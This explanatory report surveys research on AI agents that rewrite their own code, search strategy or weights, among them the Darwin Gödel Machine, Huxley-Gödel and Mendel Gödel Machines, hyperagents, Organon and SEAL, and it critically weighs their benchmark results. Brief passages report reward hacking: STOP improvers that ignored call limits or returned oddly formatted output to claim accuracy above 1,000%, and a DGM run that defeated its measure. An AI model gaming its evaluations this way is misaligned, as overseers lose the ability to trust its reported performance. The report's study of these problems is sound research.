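GPT-4 rewrote the improver without access to the bit-string task, so it couldn't tailor the improver to it. Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, on five new tasks, and it beat the seed on all of them. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, while on an assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. But some improvement was possible without self-modification. On the original task, a simple procedure that used every permitted model call for repeated improvement scored 64.2%.

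With GPT-3.5, self-improvement lowered the average score, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. The model's ideas were generally reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. One idea, replacing strings at random in a few lines of a program, did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the improver's longer code. In other runs the new improver just returned whatever it received, and progress stopped. With Mixtral, an open model, scores fell more slowly because most of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation. The loop therefore needs a model whose edits to the improver help more often than they break it. It also needs some protection against bad edits. STOP had little, because each round started from the latest improver even if it was worse than the previous one.

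Choosing by score also rewarded cheating. When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on model calls, improvers that ignored the limits scored better. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and received an accuracy of more than 1,000%.

### Building on the best version so far

SICA, the coding agent from the start of this report, applies the same idea to a whole repository. It always builds on the best version so far, which protects it from bad edits.

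Task success makes up half of the score used to pick this version, and low cost and speed make up a quarter each. The cost portion falls steadily to zero at \$10 per problem, and the speed portion falls to zero at 300 seconds. An agent that gives up immediately at no cost therefore gets 0.5, the same as one that solves a problem for \$10 just inside the time limit. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit may have held down the starting score, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower cost. Part of the rise from 17% to 53% on SWE-bench Verified thus came from the agent learning to finish within the researchers' time limit. Scores on the run's other benchmarks changed less. Between the first and last versions, file editing rose from 82% to 91%, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, from 65% to 71%.

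On mathematics and science questions, the harness may even have lowered scores. The reasoning model o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks, but the initial agent built around it averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some reasoning aids the agent later added interrupted the model's own reasoning.

They also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. If an agent started with a poor idea, such as an elaborate scheme for caching open files, it tended to keep proposing variations of that idea. Always building on the highest-scoring version makes this worse, because the agent never develops a version that scores slightly lower but could lead to better ones.

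### Giving every version a chance

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) addresses this problem by letting any working version become a parent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a deliberately basic coding agent that had one tool for shell commands and another that could view or overwrite only whole files. The foundation model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), stayed fixed.

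The DGM chooses parents at random, with probabilities that depend on each agent's benchmark score $\alpha_i$ and the number $n_i$ of its children that can still edit code.

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few chances. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

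| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

SICA's rule would pick A every time if these scores were its grades. The DGM usually picks B, and sometimes even C.

Once it has a parent, the DGM goes through these steps:

1. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of one of the parent's failed attempts and proposes one general improvement, written up like a feature request from a software user.
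2. The parent implements the request in a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
3. The child attempts 10 tasks, which check that it can still edit code at all. If it passes, it attempts 50 more.
4. On SWE-bench, a child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. Every child that still works goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

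A different model, not the agent itself, diagnoses the agent's failures. It follows instructions that people wrote, including advice on how to design tools. It also sees the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, which could let it steer the agent towards memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

A run produced 80 new agents, one per iteration. On SWE-bench, it took about two weeks and cost about \$22,000. Most of that probably went to testing, since running one agent on 60 tasks cost about \$350. Running one on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages, cost only \$5 because the agents used a cheaper model, o3-mini, for those.

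### What the Darwin Gödel Machine found

The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figures are the better estimate because most of its tasks were not used to choose the winning agent.

The agent's improvements resembled SICA's. It wrote tools to view a range of lines and to replace one piece of text with another, so it no longer had to rewrite whole files. It also began to attempt a task several times, use what it learned from earlier attempts, and have another model choose the best answer. Some of these changes use more inference compute. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the original, although cost and score did not always rise together.

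The winning SWE-bench agent descended from versions that had scored lower than their own parents at iterations 4 and 56. A system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line. Zhang and colleagues tested the value of the archive with two simpler versions:

| Choice of parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive, by the formula above | 50.0% | 38.0% |
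| Always the best agent so far, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the agent made almost no progress. The comparison with SICA's rule is less decisive but still favours the DGM. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a lucky run of the full system probably doesn't explain an eight-point gap. Higher spending may explain some of the full system's lead over the version without an archive, which cost about \$10,000 on SWE-bench, less than half as much. The DGM's frozen-improver control instead tests whether the agent became better at improving itself.

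Some of the improvements also helped with other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved the SWE-bench score less, from 20.0% to 24.5%. That agent had evolved with o3-mini, and it gained almost nothing on Polyglot when Claude models solved the tasks. Its score rose from 32.0% to 33.3% with one and from 35.6% to 36.8% with the other. Each gain is about three exercises out of 225, though Zhang and colleagues count both as evidence that the improvements generalise. Better file editing seems to have helped quite widely, but much of what the Polyglot run found was probably specific to o3-mini.

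In a separate experiment, a DGM run raised its score by defeating the measure instead of fixing the problem being measured.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

SICA and the DGM both assume that an agent with a high score is a good one to build on. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on finished runs by comparing the score used to choose each parent with the best score among its descendants. The correlations were weak. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, they were 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM, where 1 would be perfect prediction. On Polyglot, they were 0.27 and 0.38, respectively.

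The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, therefore judges an agent by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The ideal measure would be the expected score of the best agent in the clade once the budget runs out:

$$\text{CMP}(\mathcal T,a)=\mathbb E\left[\max_{a'\in C(\mathcal T_B,a)}U(a')\right]$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, $\mathcal T$ is the current tree of agents, $\mathcal T_B$ is the final tree, $C(\mathcal T_B,a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ in that tree, and $U$ is an agent's success rate. Nobody can know this value in advance, so HGM pools the clade's test results so far:

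$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a)=\frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)+n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}$$

Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 2 each, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its two children solve 6 and 7. A's clade, meaning A and its children, has a success rate of 10/30, or 33%, and B's has 17/30, or 57%. Since both agents have two children, the DGM would favour A for its higher individual score, whereas HGM would favour B for its clade's higher success rate.

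HGM doesn't always pick the highest estimate. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\tau(1+n^C_{\text{success}}),\ \tau(1+n^C_{\text{failure}})\big)$$

and edits the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has widely scattered draws, so it sometimes wins and receives more attention. The factor $\tau$ grows as the budget runs out, which narrows the draws and concentrates the search on the leading clades.

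HGM also tests agents one task at a time, rather than running every new agent on a fixed block of tasks. At each step, it either makes a new agent or runs an existing one on one more task. It makes a new agent only when $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of agents in the tree, where $N$ is the number of task attempts so far. This rule allows about 55 agents after 800 attempts. If the DGM tested every agent on 60 tasks, 800 attempts would cover only 13 agents.

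HGM's estimate predicted the success of descendants much better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot in a calculation that gave more weight to agents with more test results. Wang and colleagues excluded results that would have revealed the answer, such as those of the most successful branch. These correlations are good evidence that clade results guide the search better, but weaker evidence about an agent's skill at editing. Children inherit their parent's code, so a clade may succeed because its ancestor had a good file editor.

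Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every edit uses the same amount. HGM only estimates CMP by averaging past test results, so the proof doesn't show that HGM is close to optimal.

Wang and colleagues compared the three systems by giving each the same starting agent and at most 800 task attempts. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 edited the agents' code and the smaller GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. Two Qwen models filled the same roles on Polyglot.

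| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM scored highest on both benchmarks, but it led the DGM by about two tasks on each. SICA's SWE-bench result is incomplete because its prompts repeatedly became too long for the model after 360 attempts. The DGM also had a small budget compared with its original SWE-bench run, in which about half of the 80 new agents passed the first stage and so faced at least 60 tasks each, or roughly 2,500 attempts in total. The difference in computing time is much larger and more convincing than the difference in scores, although some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

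A larger HGM run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 attempts, and raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, leaving out the 93 that also appear in Verified. It solved 40.1% of the rest, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, so a good part of the gain carried over to new tasks. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer, so the claim of human-level design is fair on these tasks with this model.

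### Comparing attempts before making an edit

HGM changed how the search picks a parent. It left the edit itself much as it was in the DGM, with the agent working from a single failed attempt at a single task. One failure can have many causes, and some are peculiar to that task. The Mendel Gödel Machine, or MGM, published in August 2026, keeps HGM's search but gives the agent more evidence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, use three kinds of edit. If $e(a,\tau)$ stands for the record and result of agent $a$'s attempt at task $\tau$, the evidence for each kind is:

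$$E_{\text{clonal}}=\{e(a,\tau)\}$$
$$E_{\text{reaction-norm}}=\{e(a,\tau_1),\ e(a,\tau_2)\}$$
$$E_{\text{hybrid}}=\{e(a,\tau),\ e(b,\tau)\}$$

A clonal mutation is the old method. A reaction-norm mutation compares the same agent's attempts at two tasks, at least one of them a failure, to find a recurring weakness. A cross-lineage hybridization compares attempts at one task by agents from different branches. If agent $b$ solved the task and agent $a$ did not, $a$ studies $b$'s method and adapts it to its own code, without copying $b$'s code directly.

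MGM picks a kind of edit at random, using preset weights, from those for which it has enough evidence. It also tests agents more often on tasks that some other agent has already failed, so that it can compare attempts from different branches. These comparisons reuse existing records, so they need no extra task attempts.

The theoretical argument treats an agent as a list of features, some of them faulty. The chance that an edit repairs a fault is

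$$p_f = s\cdot\Pr_{\ell\sim C(E)}\big[\ell\in M(a)\big]$$

where $C(E)$ is the set of features that the evidence puts under suspicion, $M(a)$ is the set of faulty ones, and $s$ is the chance of a successful repair once the agent has found a real fault. Suppose a failed task depends on six features, one of them faulty. A random guess finds the fault one time in six. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those features with the first, the chance rises to one in two. The argument depends on the two failures having a common cause, and in practice the agent has to judge that for itself. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which MGM beat HGM and the DGM, but they set the size of the diagnostic advantage themselves. When they set it to zero, MGM behaved like HGM. Whether real agents get this advantage is a matter for the experiments.

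Liu and colleagues ran HGM and MGM from the same starting agent with the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each system had 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On the SWE-bench subset, HGM raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% and MGM to 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. The difference was much larger on Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 50.8%, HGM 77.9% and MGM 93.2%. The two systems used similar amounts of time and similar numbers of tokens per step, so extra compute probably doesn't explain MGM's lead.

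The agents that had evolved on Polyglot then attempted tasks from two harder benchmarks related to SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Pro, the starting agent scored 16.7%, HGM's agent 13.3% and MGM's 26.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the scores were 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0%, in the same order. MGM's changes seem to include something generally useful, while HGM's gain of 27 points on Polyglot hardly transferred.

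Liu and colleagues also removed each new kind of edit in turn. Without reaction-norm mutations, MGM scored 79.7% on Polyglot, and without hybridizations it scored 74.6%. HGM, which has neither kind of edit, scored 77.9%, higher than MGM without hybridizations. Reaction-norm mutations may be harmful on their own, but run-to-run variation of several points is a likelier explanation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs. MGM's 15-point lead over HGM on Polyglot may well hold up in repeated runs, but its three-task lead on SWE-bench could easily disappear. They compared MGM only with HGM, and they allowed 200 attempts where Wang and colleagues had allowed 800, so nobody yet knows whether the advantage lasts in longer searches.

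According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), another variant, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, adds an agent that reviews each Polyglot attempt before the full evaluation, and this reviewer evolves along with the coding agent.

### Why the older scores are out of date

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the systems' results on SWE-bench subsets: 53% for SICA, 50.0% for the DGM, 56.7% for HGM and 78.3% for MGM. These scores are not evidence that the methods kept getting better. MGM's starting agent scored 68.3% before any self-modification, already more than HGM's final agent scored on the same 60 tasks. Most of the difference between the two systems therefore existed before MGM made its first edit, most likely because MGM used a newer foundation model.

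Agents designed by people improved just as quickly. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best systems passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024, before the DGM appeared, and 70% by late 2025. The DGM's 50% was comparable to the score of the best open-source agent the benchmark's organisers had checked at the time, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it was lower than the scores of closed commercial agents.

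The benchmark has also become less informative. Professional developers checked that its tasks had fair tests and clear descriptions (*UTBoost*, 2025), but the tasks are public, so newer models may have seen the solutions in training. To address this, Wang and colleagues also tested their agent on SWE-Bench-Live, a more recent collection, where it scored 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, compared with a previous best of 24.7%. The 60-task subset that the DGM, HGM and MGM share is narrower still, since every task comes from either Django, a web framework, or Sphinx, a documentation tool.

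The top Polyglot scores are now close to 100%. MGM's evolved agent scored 93.3% on all 225 exercises with the Qwen model and 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with the 30.7% that the DGM reported with o3-mini in 2025.

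## Agents that can rewrite the part that proposes changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code, but it can't change the hand-written prompt that another model follows to decide what needs improving. That prompt asks for better coding ability throughout the run.

This works in coding because an agent that gets better at fixing bugs probably also gets better at editing itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent in this way, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents*. They tested the original DGM on two tasks outside coding, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for a robot, and its median score on each task was zero. It did much better after people rewrote the prompt for those tasks.

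### One program for both jobs

A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and an improver that can edit the whole program, including itself. Zhang and colleagues kept the first version simple. Its task agent makes one call to a foundation model, which gives the task and specifies the format of the answer. Its improver has a shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. The improver also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left.

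When the agents worked on papers and robots together, each round went as follows:

1. The outer loop picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent's improver looks through the earlier results and edits a copy of the whole program.
3. The new version reviews 10 papers and writes reward functions for three robot training runs. If it fails completely at either task, it gets zero for everything it has not attempted.
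4. Otherwise it goes on to the full training set of 100 papers and six robot runs.
5. If the new version still runs, it enters the archive. If the outer loop later picks it as a parent, its own edited improver makes the next changes.

The improver may change prompts, tools, memory, error handling, and the number and order of model calls. The evaluator and the tasks stay fixed, and so does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. That rule is the DGM's formula with one adjustment. The DGM compares each agent's score $\alpha_i$ with a fixed 50%, while the new rule compares it with $\alpha_{mid}$, the average of the three best scores in the archive:

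$$s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{mid})}}$$

As before, the outer loop divides this value by one plus the number of working children. Suppose the three best agents score 80%, 85% and 90%. The old formula gives the weakest 0.95 and the strongest 0.98, which are almost the same. The new formula gives them 0.38 and 0.62, so the search keeps favouring better agents as scores rise.

In a side experiment, the agents could also rewrite this rule. Their rules beat random selection but not the hand-designed rule, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*.

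### What the agents built for themselves

The first improver had no way to keep notes. Without being asked, some later versions wrote themselves a performance tracker, which stores each version's score and calculates a trend by subtracting the average of five earlier scores from the average of the latest five.

They also built a memory to store conclusions and plans. In one run, the agent used its notes to compare version 55, which predicted 63% of decisions correctly but accepted only a quarter of the papers, with version 64, which was right 61% of the time and accepted about half. The agent planned to combine version 55's critical reasoning with version 64's balance. A later version accepted 94% of the papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The agent recorded this as an overcorrection and rewrote the reviewing prompt to include explicit grounds for rejection.

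These notes are useful for spotting a bias as large as a 94% acceptance rate, but less reliable about small differences. The agent called version 55 the most accurate, but it made only two more correct decisions than version 64 on 100 papers. Based on reading the agents' code and notes, Zhang and colleagues credit the tracker and the memory with helping hyperagents improve agents for new tasks.

### How far hyperagents improved

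Zhang and colleagues ran the system five times in each setting, for 80 rounds on coding and 100 rounds on papers and robots together. The table gives median scores on the full Polyglot benchmark and on held-out tests for the other two tasks.

| Task | First agent | Best evolved agent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Polyglot) | 8.4% | 26.7% | 23.1–28.0% |
| Paper review | 0% | 71.0% | 59.0–75.0% |
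| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.355–0.436 |

In coding, the DGM improved from 14.2% to 30.7% with the same models and number of rounds, so making the improver editable brought no visible advantage there. This is unsurprising because people had designed the DGM's fixed step for coding.

The starting score of zero in paper review exaggerates how much the agents learned about reviewing. The first agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning to format answers correctly. The acceptance rates in the agent's own notes imply that about half the papers had been accepted, so guessing in the right format would score around 50%. The evolved agents beat that by about 20 points, which is a fairer measure of what they learned. An existing human-designed AI reviewer scored 63%, which is within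 the interval for the evolved agents.

The best reviewer's code shows both kinds of progress. Early edits improved how the program extracted an answer and added an instruction for the model to reply with exactly "accept" or "reject". Later edits added a list of common weaknesses, then a two-stage procedure that rejects a paper with one critical flaw or at least two significant ones.

The robot result is better evidence of a general skill because the test differed from the training task. During the search, agents wrote reward functions to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward. In the test, they had to write a reward function that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The first agent's functions usually failed to compile or taught the robot nothing useful. The evolved agents nearly always got the robot to jump, which works better than standing tall. Their median score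 was 0.372, slightly higher than the 0.348 from a standard reward function based directly on height. However, the test covered only one new task, repeated six times.

Hyperagents also scored higher than a version in which the original improver made every edit, which is more direct evidence that changes to the improver mattered.

### Learning from the editing itself

Hyperagents need a score for every new version, and scoring is expensive. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) tried searching without scores. Their agent learns from records of its earlier attempts to modify itself, which contain its reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the code it changed. A record might show that an edit failed because the agent had not read the right part of a file.

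The search starts from a simple agent adapted from the DGM and follows two lines of descent. Agents in one line are told to develop missing capabilities, and agents in the other are told to get better at changing course when something goes wrong. The initial agent first edits itself once under each instruction, and the system keeps the records of both edits but discards the edited agents. Then, for ten generations, the current agent in each line reads both lines' records from the previous generation and edits a copy of itself, which does the next round of editing. The agents may run local checks on their code, but they see no benchmark tasks or results.

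The agents built many of these tools because long records were hard to read. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol added a viewer for ranges of lines, a text search with limited output, and a special reader for the records. In the DeepSeek run, one lineage of agents shortened long search results by keeping only the beginning and end of each line, which could hide the matching text. The other lineage read about this change and corrected the tool to show the text around each match. The first lineage then reproduced the fault and adopted the correction.

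Smaller models from the same families solved the benchmark tasks. Yang and colleagues tested the final agent in each line without using scores to choose between generations:

| Benchmark and number of tasks | Models | Initial agent | Capability line | Adaptive line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 | GPT | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 | DeepSeek | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
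| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 | GPT | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 | DeepSeek | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 | GPT | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 | DeepSeek | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

Ten of the twelve evolved results are higher than the initial agent's, one is the same and one is lower. The largest gain is ten tasks out of 89, but several are only two to four tasks. Yang and colleagues ran only one search per model family, and each search produced just two final agents, so it isn't clear how often a new search would do as well. The evolved agents were also cheaper to run in most settings. DeepSeek's adaptive agent cost 38.5% less than the initial agent on the Multilingual tasks that both solved.

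Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When the initial agent did all the editing, average success on SWE-bench Verified was 74.6% with GPT and 83.8% with DeepSeek, compared with 76.2% and 86.7% for the full method. Counting both final agents, those differences are four and seven successes out of 240 attempts. Removing the earlier records led to five and seven fewer successes. All four differences favour the full method, but they are small enough that luck could explain them.

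The method was competitive with searches that do use scores. Yang and colleagues ran two of these, each making ten revisions guided by scores on ten SWE-bench tasks. With GPT, the agent from the better of the two solved 77.3% of the remaining 110 Verified tasks, and the SelfSearch agents solved 78.2% and 75.5%. With DeepSeek, the better score-based search reached 86.4%, and both SelfSearch agents reached 87.3%. SelfSearch cost \$6.52 with GPT and \$4.03 with DeepSeek, while the other searches cost between \$7.53 and \$12.35. Yang and colleagues note that the budgets were not matched. Ten tasks also give only a rough score, so the score-based searches might have done better with more tasks.

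One DeepSeek agent solved 73 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks when given more reasoning and higher execution limits. This matched the score of Codex, the best of nine harnesses in a public comparison using the same model. Yang and colleagues report no score for the initial agent under these conditions, so we can't tell from this result how much the search contributed.

SelfSearch still depends on the overlap between self-editing and coding. All three benchmarks involve working with files or a terminal, and the most widely used new tool, which replaces an exact piece of text, is as useful for fixing other programs as for editing the agent. By contrast, the GPT agents never used their record reader on a benchmark task. Reading about failed code edits would probably be less useful to an agent that reviews papers.

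### Revising the search while it runs

In *SelfSearch*, agents modify themselves first and solve tasks later. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does both in one run. The agent searches for the best program for a single problem, such as speeding up a GPU routine. It keeps a population of candidate programs, chooses some as parents, and has helper agents write variations of them. It may produce at most 100 candidates.

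Organon chooses the size of each batch, and after each one it can inspect the results and change its own method. It can rewrite the rules for choosing parents and keeping candidates, the instructions to the helpers, its memory, its diagnostic tools, or the loop that coordinates them. The official scoring function and the limit of 100 stay fixed. The candidates and their history carry over after each revision, and Organon can undo a change that doesn't work.

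Over 21 problems, it made between two and 22 revisions per run, some to correct its own mistakes. In one contest problem, it had written a survival rule that kept the five weakest candidates and discarded the strong ones. It corrected the rule and revived a discarded candidate, and the eventual winner descended from that candidate. When packing 26 circles into a square, it noticed that its best program produced a slightly different arrangement each time. It saved the best arrangement as data for the helpers to build on, and the next batch brought the first improvement after a plateau of 17 attempts.

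Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other search methods, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, using the same main model and the same limit on the number of candidates. Organon scored highest on all ten contest problems, averaging 2,479, compared with 2,056 for EvoX, the next best. It also scored highest on three of four GPU routines and one of three mathematical problems. It won three of four computer systems problems and tied on the other, though two of the wins were by tiny margins. The limit covers only candidates, so Organon's diagnostic work, repairs and repeated measurements did not count toward it.

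### Why progress after a revision is weak evidence

In seven of the 21 runs, all improvement over the starting program came after Organon first revised itself. But in those runs, it made that revision after only two to eight attempts, with more than 90 remaining.

Suppose a search that cannot modify itself has a 5% chance of finding an improvement on each attempt. The chance that its first five attempts all fail is $0.95^5$, or 77%, and it is almost certain to find at least one improvement in the next 95. If Organon made a useless revision after the fifth attempt, all the progress would still come after that revision about three times out of four.

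The timing of revisions makes the comparison weaker still. Organon looks for something to change when its early candidates fail, so the first revision often comes at a low point, and results might have recovered anyway. Later attempts also benefit from a longer record of what has been tried, which even an unmodified search could use. For the same reasons, it means little that at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision in 14 of the 21 runs, especially since the median run had used only four attempts by then.

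A proper controlled comparison would run the same agent on the same problem with the same resources, with and without self-revision, several times each. Ahmed and colleagues ran Organon only once per problem and had no such control. They say plainly that timing doesn't identify what caused the progress, and they leave controlled comparisons to future work.

The other search methods are a rough check on the seven runs. The first four rows show results on contest problems, and the last two show speeds relative to standard code.

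| Problem | Attempts before first revision | Starting program | Best other method | Organon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 5 | 1,186 | 1,265 | 1,323 |
| Balancing by Balance | 3 | 1,371 | 1,901 | 2,017 |
| Recurring Cleaning Route | 4 | 1,731 | 2,015 | 2,188 |
| Purse Seine Fishing | 5 | 2,847 | 2,974 | 3,140 |
| Load balancing | 2 | 0.1267 | 0.1471 | 0.1473 |
| LayerNorm GPU routine | 8 | 0.99× | 17.44× | 18.70× |
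| ConvDiv GPU routine | 3 | 0.95× | 3.34× | 5.58× |

The best of the other methods achieved between 43% and 99% of Organon's gain on these problems, which means that much of the progress was possible without Organon's revisions. Organon's lead might come from self-modification, but the methods differ in other ways, and EvoX also revises parts of its own search strategy.

The LayerNorm run has the most direct evidence that a revision helped. Organon discovered that the scoring software recognised code written in Triton, a language for GPU programs, only if the line importing it was not indented. Seven of the first eight candidates had failed for this reason alone, and one of them ran 12.44 times as fast as the standard code once the indent was removed. This is much better evidence than a gain that came after a revision, because it compares the same candidate with and without the correction.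 However, the correction removed a formatting obstacle, and the three other methods ran 16 to 17 times as fast as the standard code on the same problem without Organon.

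## Models that change their own weights or training

Organon and the hyperagents rewrite code and prompts but don't change the foundation model they call. A model's weights hold what it has learned, so editing them can change what it knows or how it reasons without any new prompt or tool. Weights are hard to interpret, though, and one change can affect many unrelated abilities.

The natural comparison for any such edit is ordinary fine-tuning, or further training on suitable examples. If fine-tuning with the same resources gives the same gain, the self-modification has added little.

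### Writing one's own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a model write the material for its own fine-tuning. Their system, SEAL, has two nested loops. When the task is to learn the facts in a short passage, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications, which Zweiger and colleagues call a self-edit. It writes five different self-edits for each passage.
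2. In the inner loop, a standard fine-tuning procedure trains a separate copy of the model on each one.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. In the outer loop, the original model trains on the self-edit whose copy scored best, so it becomes more likely to write similar ones. The trial copies play no further part.

If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $C$ for the passage and $\tau$ for the questions, the inner loop computes

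$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, SE), \qquad SE \sim \text{LM}_\theta(\cdot \mid C)$$

where SE is the self-edit and SFT is supervised fine-tuning. The outer loop changes $\theta$ to increase the expected reward $r(SE,\tau,\theta)$, which depends on how well the copy with weights $\theta'$ answers. A self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one, so the model writes new ones in every round.

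Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of the outer loop on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using 50 passages per round. They then tested it on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model learned one passage at a time in one test and 200 passages together in the other.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
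| Passage and implications by the model before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications by the model after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on the passage alone barely helped, so the self-written material clearly made a difference. The outer loop added another 7.3 points in the one-passage test. This comes close to directly measuring a recursive gain, because the model had become better at producing material for its own improvement. However, the comparison did not use quite equal resources, since the self-edits tended to become more detailed. Zweiger and colleagues found that asking for longer self-edits also raised the score, but the outer loop still added a similar amount on top of that.

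The methods did not use equal compute either. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 tests in two rounds would take four to six hours if run one after another. Fine-tuning on implications written by GPT-4.1 needed no outer loop and came within 0.7 points of SEAL on single passages. With 200 passages, SEAL beat GPT-4.1's material by 4.4 points, but its lead over the model's own earlier material shrank to 2.8 points, about 27 of 974 questions. The model could also answer questions about these passages well when they were in its prompt, so training them into its weights is useful mainly when the prompt can't include them.

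In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to fine-tune itself on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. For each self-edit, it picked from options that people had written, such as rotating the examples or changing the learning rate. After training in the outer loop, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with eight of 40 (20%) before. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each. A fine-tuning setup designed by people solved all the puzzles, partly because Zweiger and colleagues had kept only those that a good setup could solve. Still, SEAL had not yet matched a competent human choice of settings.

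When Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages also fell gradually, although it did not collapse. Their reward covered only the current passage, so the outer loop never penalised this forgetting. New training changes the same weights that store older knowledge, whereas a coding agent can add a tool without losing its old ones.

People still set much of SEAL's process in advance. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that a self-edit could in principle be any program that updates the system, but that SEAL's self-edits contain only training data and settings for a fixed update procedure. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, and the model doesn't write either. Accuracy rose little after the second round, so there is no sign yet that the improvement compounds.

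### Editing weights without training

A model can also write new values directly into its weights. The self-referential weight matrix did this in the 1990s and again in 2022, but gradient descent had trained it to do so. Fan, He and colleagues gave this task to Qwen3.5-27B, an ordinary open model with 27 billion weights, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint posted on 16 November 2026.

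The model first receives a report on its answers to practice math problems. It then works in a session, taking one action per turn. It can run Python code that reads or changes its weights, answer practice problems with and without its current edit, or inspect its hidden states, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A session allows 200 code runs and 20 self-tests, which the paper calls forward passes. Each self-test can produce up to 512 answers.

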